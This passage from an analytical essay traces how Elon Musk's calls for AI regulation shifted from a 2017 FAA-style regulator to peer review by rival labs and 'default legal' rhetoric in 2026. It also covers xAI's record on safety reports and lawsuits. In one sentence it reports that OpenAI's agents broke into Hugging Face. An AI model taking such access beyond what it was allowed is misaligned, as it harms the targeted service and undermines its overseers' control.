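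He repeated this view to senators on 13 September at the AI Insight Forum, a three-hour private meeting. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, had invited technology executives including Altman, Zuckerberg and Gates. Edgerton (2023), in *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword*, reported that Musk warned that a technology capable of great good could also destroy civilisation. Outside, he told reporters, "It's important for us to have a referee", according to Shepardson, Warburton and Stone (2023) in *Tech titans meet US lawmakers, Musk seeks 'referee' for AI*.

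Sources differ on how firmly Musk asked for an agency. *Tech Titans Convene in Washington for First AI Insight Forum* (Parisi, 2023) reports that he called for a federal department of AI. In Fox Business' *Musk says AI industry needs a 'referee'*, he only predicted an agency, saying that a body like the FAA was "likely at some point". He thought Congress was "not yet" ready to regulate AI and should not start by "jumping in at the deep end and making rules".

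Senator Josh Hawley objected that Congress was taking private advice from the biggest monopolists (Confino, 2023). He had a point, since the public could not hear what the companies told senators. The executives loosely endorsed regulation but agreed on little about its form (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023). Schumer held eight more forums that autumn. In May 2024 he and three colleagues published a plan that proposed spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research and left rules to the Senate's committees. As before, officials had learned more about AI and decided to spend more on it.

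On 1 November Musk attended the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. James reported for Reuters that Musk hoped it would establish a "third-party referee" that could watch the leading companies and "at least sound the alarm". Musk said he did not know what fair rules would be, but "you've got to start with insight before you do oversight". He also worried that governments would "jump the gun" and make rules without enough knowledge, according to Villegas (2023) in *Elon Musk calls for the AI summit to establish 'third-party referee'*. In 2017 he had worried that they would act too late.

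The next day Musk spoke on stage with the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, at an event officially separate from the summit (CSIS, *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*). Musk said regulation "will be annoying" but that having a referee was a good thing (Seal, 2023, *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’*).

The referee Musk described at Bletchley could only raise an alarm, whereas a sports referee can stop play and send a player off. The same week, Britain announced a similar body, an AI Safety Institute that would test advanced models. The institute has expertise, but it depends on companies for access and cannot keep a model off the market.

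### The requests side by side

| | Musk in 2017 | The pause letter, March 2023 | Musk's own remarks, April to November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | Government gains insight | Developers stop training | Government or an independent group gains insight |
| Responsible body | A new regulatory agency | Developers, then governments; new AI regulators later | A government body, perhaps like the FAA; at Bletchley, a third-party referee |
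| Power to halt | The regulator orders every company to pause until it is convinced of safety | A government moratorium if developers do not stop themselves | None described; the referee can "at least" sound the alarm |
| Trigger | Not defined | Training a system more powerful than GPT-4 | Not defined; the leading companies |
| Length of a halt | Until the regulator is convinced | At least six months, starting immediately | None proposed |
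| International reach | Not mentioned to the governors | All laboratories and "all key actors" | An "international consensus" on insight |

The last entry comes from City AM's *Elon Musk says AI one of the 'biggest threats' to humanity*. Musk had suggested international oversight in 2014 and 2020, but not in his 2017 speech.

Musk held much the same view in 2023 as in 2017, that officials should gain insight into AI before making rules, and he still used the aviation comparison. The letter called for a halt first, with the rules worked out during it. Someone could hold both views, for instance by wanting officials to learn about AI while companies wait, but Musk did not connect them. His remarks in autumn 2023 were milder than both the letter and his 2017 proposal to the governors.

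### A competitor founded in the same month

Musk incorporated a competitor, X.AI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023, 13 days before the letter's date. In April the press reported that he had bought about 10,000 specialised processors for an AI project at Twitter, which he owned. That month he also told Carlson that he would build a "TruthGPT". He introduced the company, xAI, on 12 July, and it released its first chatbot, Grok, to a limited group of users on the weekend after the Bletchley summit.

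Musk may have wanted his competitors to wait for him. The letter's proposed six-month halt on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would barely have slowed xAI, which could have hired staff, bought chips and trained anything up to that level in the meantime. In xAI's own tests, the first Grok was still weaker than GPT-4. Emad Mostaque, who signed the letter and ran Stability AI, was in a similar position.

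But the suspicion does not explain why Musk had made much the same argument since 2014, when he had no laboratory, or why Yoshua Bengio and other academics also signed. Musk may well have been sincerely worried while also knowing that a halt would suit him.

When he introduced xAI, Musk said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but this did not seem realistic, so he would try to build it in a good way. Three years later he told *The Economist* that "all roads lead to acceleration" and that "you can just sort of be sad about it or join the club", according to MyJoyOnline's *'Let's enjoy the ride' says Elon Musk, as AI fears mount*.

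After 2023 Musk kept the premise of the race argument, that no company can slow down alone, but used it as a reason to join in instead of a reason for regulation. Each new competitor makes it harder for any company to slow down alone, especially a well-funded one run by the world's richest man. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in his 2026 trial against OpenAI, called it ironic that Musk was building a company in the same business despite the dangers his side described.

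xAI also gave outsiders less insight than its main American competitors did. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it joined other developers in promising to publish a plan for managing severe risks. It produced a draft in February 2025, missed its own deadline for revising it that May, and published the final version in August. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without the safety report that its competitors usually publish with a major model, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it in public. The report followed about six weeks later. These delays broke no law, which is roughly the situation Musk had complained about in 2017.

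### Support for a California law

The best evidence that Musk was sincere is his statement on 26 August 2024 that California "should probably pass" SB 1047, the safety bill that OpenAI opposed. He said this was a tough call that would upset some people, and that he had advocated AI regulation for more than 20 years.

Unlike the 2023 letter, the bill would have put duties on his own company almost at once. That summer, by Musk's account, xAI had started training on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Memphis. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and if training achieves 40% of that, the whole cluster manages 4 × 10^19. It would reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations in

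10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19 operations a second) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 29 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the same run would cost about $139 million, which is above the bill's other threshold of $100 million.

The bill would also have burdened OpenAI, which Musk was suing at the time. Still, he supported a binding rule that would soon have covered his own company, though it was milder than his 2017 plan.

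### Inside the Trump administration

Musk had more influence over the federal government in early 2025 than any other technology executive. He led the Department of Government Efficiency, which cut staff and spending across agencies, and for months he was the administration's most prominent figure after Trump, according to WFTV's *Musk backs away from MAGA after Republicans' midterm losses*. Trump had revoked Biden's reporting order on his first day back in office. The order was the closest thing the United States had to government insight into advanced AI, and Musk does not seem to have publicly asked for a replacement.

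The cuts also reached the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates Tesla. In February 2025 it lost about 4% of its staff, including several people who worked on the safety of automated vehicles. Reuters had reported in December 2024 that Trump's transition team wanted to drop the 2021 crash-reporting order, which Tesla disliked. The agency kept the order but loosened it in April 2025.

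There is no public proof that Musk personally asked for either change, but he had an obvious conflict of interest either way. These events are the strongest evidence against his claim that he wanted regulators to gain insight before making rules, because officials were using the crash reports to learn from a technology's failures before deciding how to regulate it.

### The EU code and the lawsuits

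At the end of July 2025, xAI agreed to sign only the safety and security chapter of the EU's three-chapter voluntary code for general-purpose AI models. It said other parts were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Its main American competitors signed the whole code, except Meta, which signed none of it.

Signing the safety chapter, which covers the severe risks of the most powerful models, fits what Musk had said about AI for a decade. Refusing the transparency chapter fits poorly with those statements, because companies that sign it promise to keep records of how they built a model and to share them with regulators on request, giving regulators a form of insight. xAI must still meet the legal duty behind the chapter, but it has to find its own way to show compliance.

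In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish a summary of the data they trained their models on. The company argued that this would expose trade secrets and compel speech. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. In April xAI sued Colorado over a law meant to stop AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending, and the US Justice Department joined the suit on the company's side.

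Neither lawsuit directly contradicts Musk's early proposal. He had wanted officials, not competitors, to see inside AI companies, and a regulator can keep information confidential that would be exposed on a public web page. Colorado's law dealt with present harms, which his critics cared about more than he did. But a summary of training data is a much milder demand than an order to stop work, and it is hard to imagine the company accepting inspections on the scale an FAA for AI would need.

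### Peer review by rivals

By July 2026 Musk wanted competing companies to oversee AI safety, a job he had once wanted a regulator to do. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* reports on his interview with *The Economist*, recorded the day before OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. He suggested that the leading companies hold a safety call every few weeks and review one another's most advanced models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort. Soha's *Elon Musk công khai ý tưởng về tương lai công nghệ AI* adds that each review would last one or two weeks, that Musk thought the scheme would work only if both American and Chinese laboratories joined, and that he was willing to put aside his quarrel with Altman for it.

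Unlike every earlier version, the proposal doesn't require years of hiring and training officials, because engineers at rival companies already understand these systems. Those engineers also have a commercial reason to look hard for faults.

Reviewers have an equally good reason to exaggerate problems, since each week of delay helps their own product. Or they may go easy on a competitor who will soon be reviewing them. Musk's plan therefore needs a regulator to settle disputes. If six companies each release four major models a year, every company has 20 rival models to examine, which would take 40 weeks at two weeks each. Like a licence required only at release, the review would also have come too late to stop the Hugging Face attack.

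In the same interview, Musk said that superintelligence was now inevitable and that there was no point trying to stop or slow it, according to Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026). The Hungarian newspaper Népszava quoted him as saying that even if a stop button existed, people probably shouldn't press it. It noted that he had earlier put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20% and did not withdraw the figure. Someone who expects enormous benefits can hold both views without contradiction. But Musk still believed that AI threatened civilisation, as he had argued in 2017, and no longer drew the same conclusion from it.

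### "Default legal" and "Dario is right"

On 1 September 2026 Musk told a meeting of G20 ministers by video that technology needs an environment "relatively free of regulation", where new things are "default legal as opposed to default illegal". He criticised the European Union for taking the opposite approach, according to Vanguard's *Musk defends AI data centers, slams EU rules at G20* (2026). New airliners are "default illegal" in this sense, as new AI systems would have been under the regulator Musk described to the governors in 2017. At the same meeting David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that regulating the most advanced models as closely as aircraft or medicines "would be a disaster", although Musk had once asked for almost exactly that.

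Eleven days later Amodei published his call for a slower pace, and Musk posted "Dario is right". The Times of Israel's *Tech bosses Sam Altman and Elon Musk back slowing AI development* (2026) reproduces his post beside Altman's. Unlike Altman, Musk made no promise on behalf of his company. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, wrote that Musk gave up nothing by posting those three words. Trump rejected a slowdown two days after Musk's post (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*), and Grech noted on 17 September that neither Musk nor Altman had since defended the idea in public. xAI did sign the voluntary White House accord at the end of the month.

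Musk may have meant that ordinary technology should not need prior approval while the most powerful AI should slow down. Many people hold that view, and it would reconcile his two statements, but he did not say so. In July he had also said that slowing down was impossible.

### After the midterm elections

Musk spent more than $400 million on Trump-allied Republicans in the November 2026 elections, according to WFTV. Democrats won control of Congress after campaigning for tighter control of AI companies. On 5 November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, called for an immediate pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Musk replied "It's a Brave New World" and did not explain further (Roy, *It's a Brave New World*, 2026).

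Ansari supports a bill that would stop advanced AI development until a new federal department of AI sets safety rules. The bill resembles the moratorium Musk supported in 2023 and the department that Parisi reported he asked for that September, but it adds prison terms of up to 20 years.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published a report the same month that is closer to the 2017 plan. The Los Angeles Times column *Elon abandons Trump, but AI marches on* (2026) says that under its main proposals, outside bodies would check companies against minimum safety standards, companies would tell the state how far their AI had progressed in improving itself, and the state could order an emergency shutdown. The columnist, Anita Chabria, did not report Musk's opinion of these proposals. She thought he would say whatever pleased those in power, but her example was his new claim that he was "not MAGA",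 not his views on AI.

Musk now has some power to slow a leading AI company, because SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026, rents computing power to Anthropic. He told an audience in New York that he would end the contracts if Anthropic did something "really terrible for the world", according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Names 2 Anthropic Favorites Ahead Of Its IPO*. He alone would decide what met that description, though Anthropic could look for computing power elsewhere.

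The contracts also give him a reason to oppose the kind of halt he once requested. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, and it can leave with three to six months' notice. Musk said severe limits on AI were the worst case for the business, because Anthropic could not use the computers. Losing six months of payments at that rate would cost SpaceX about $18.6 billion.
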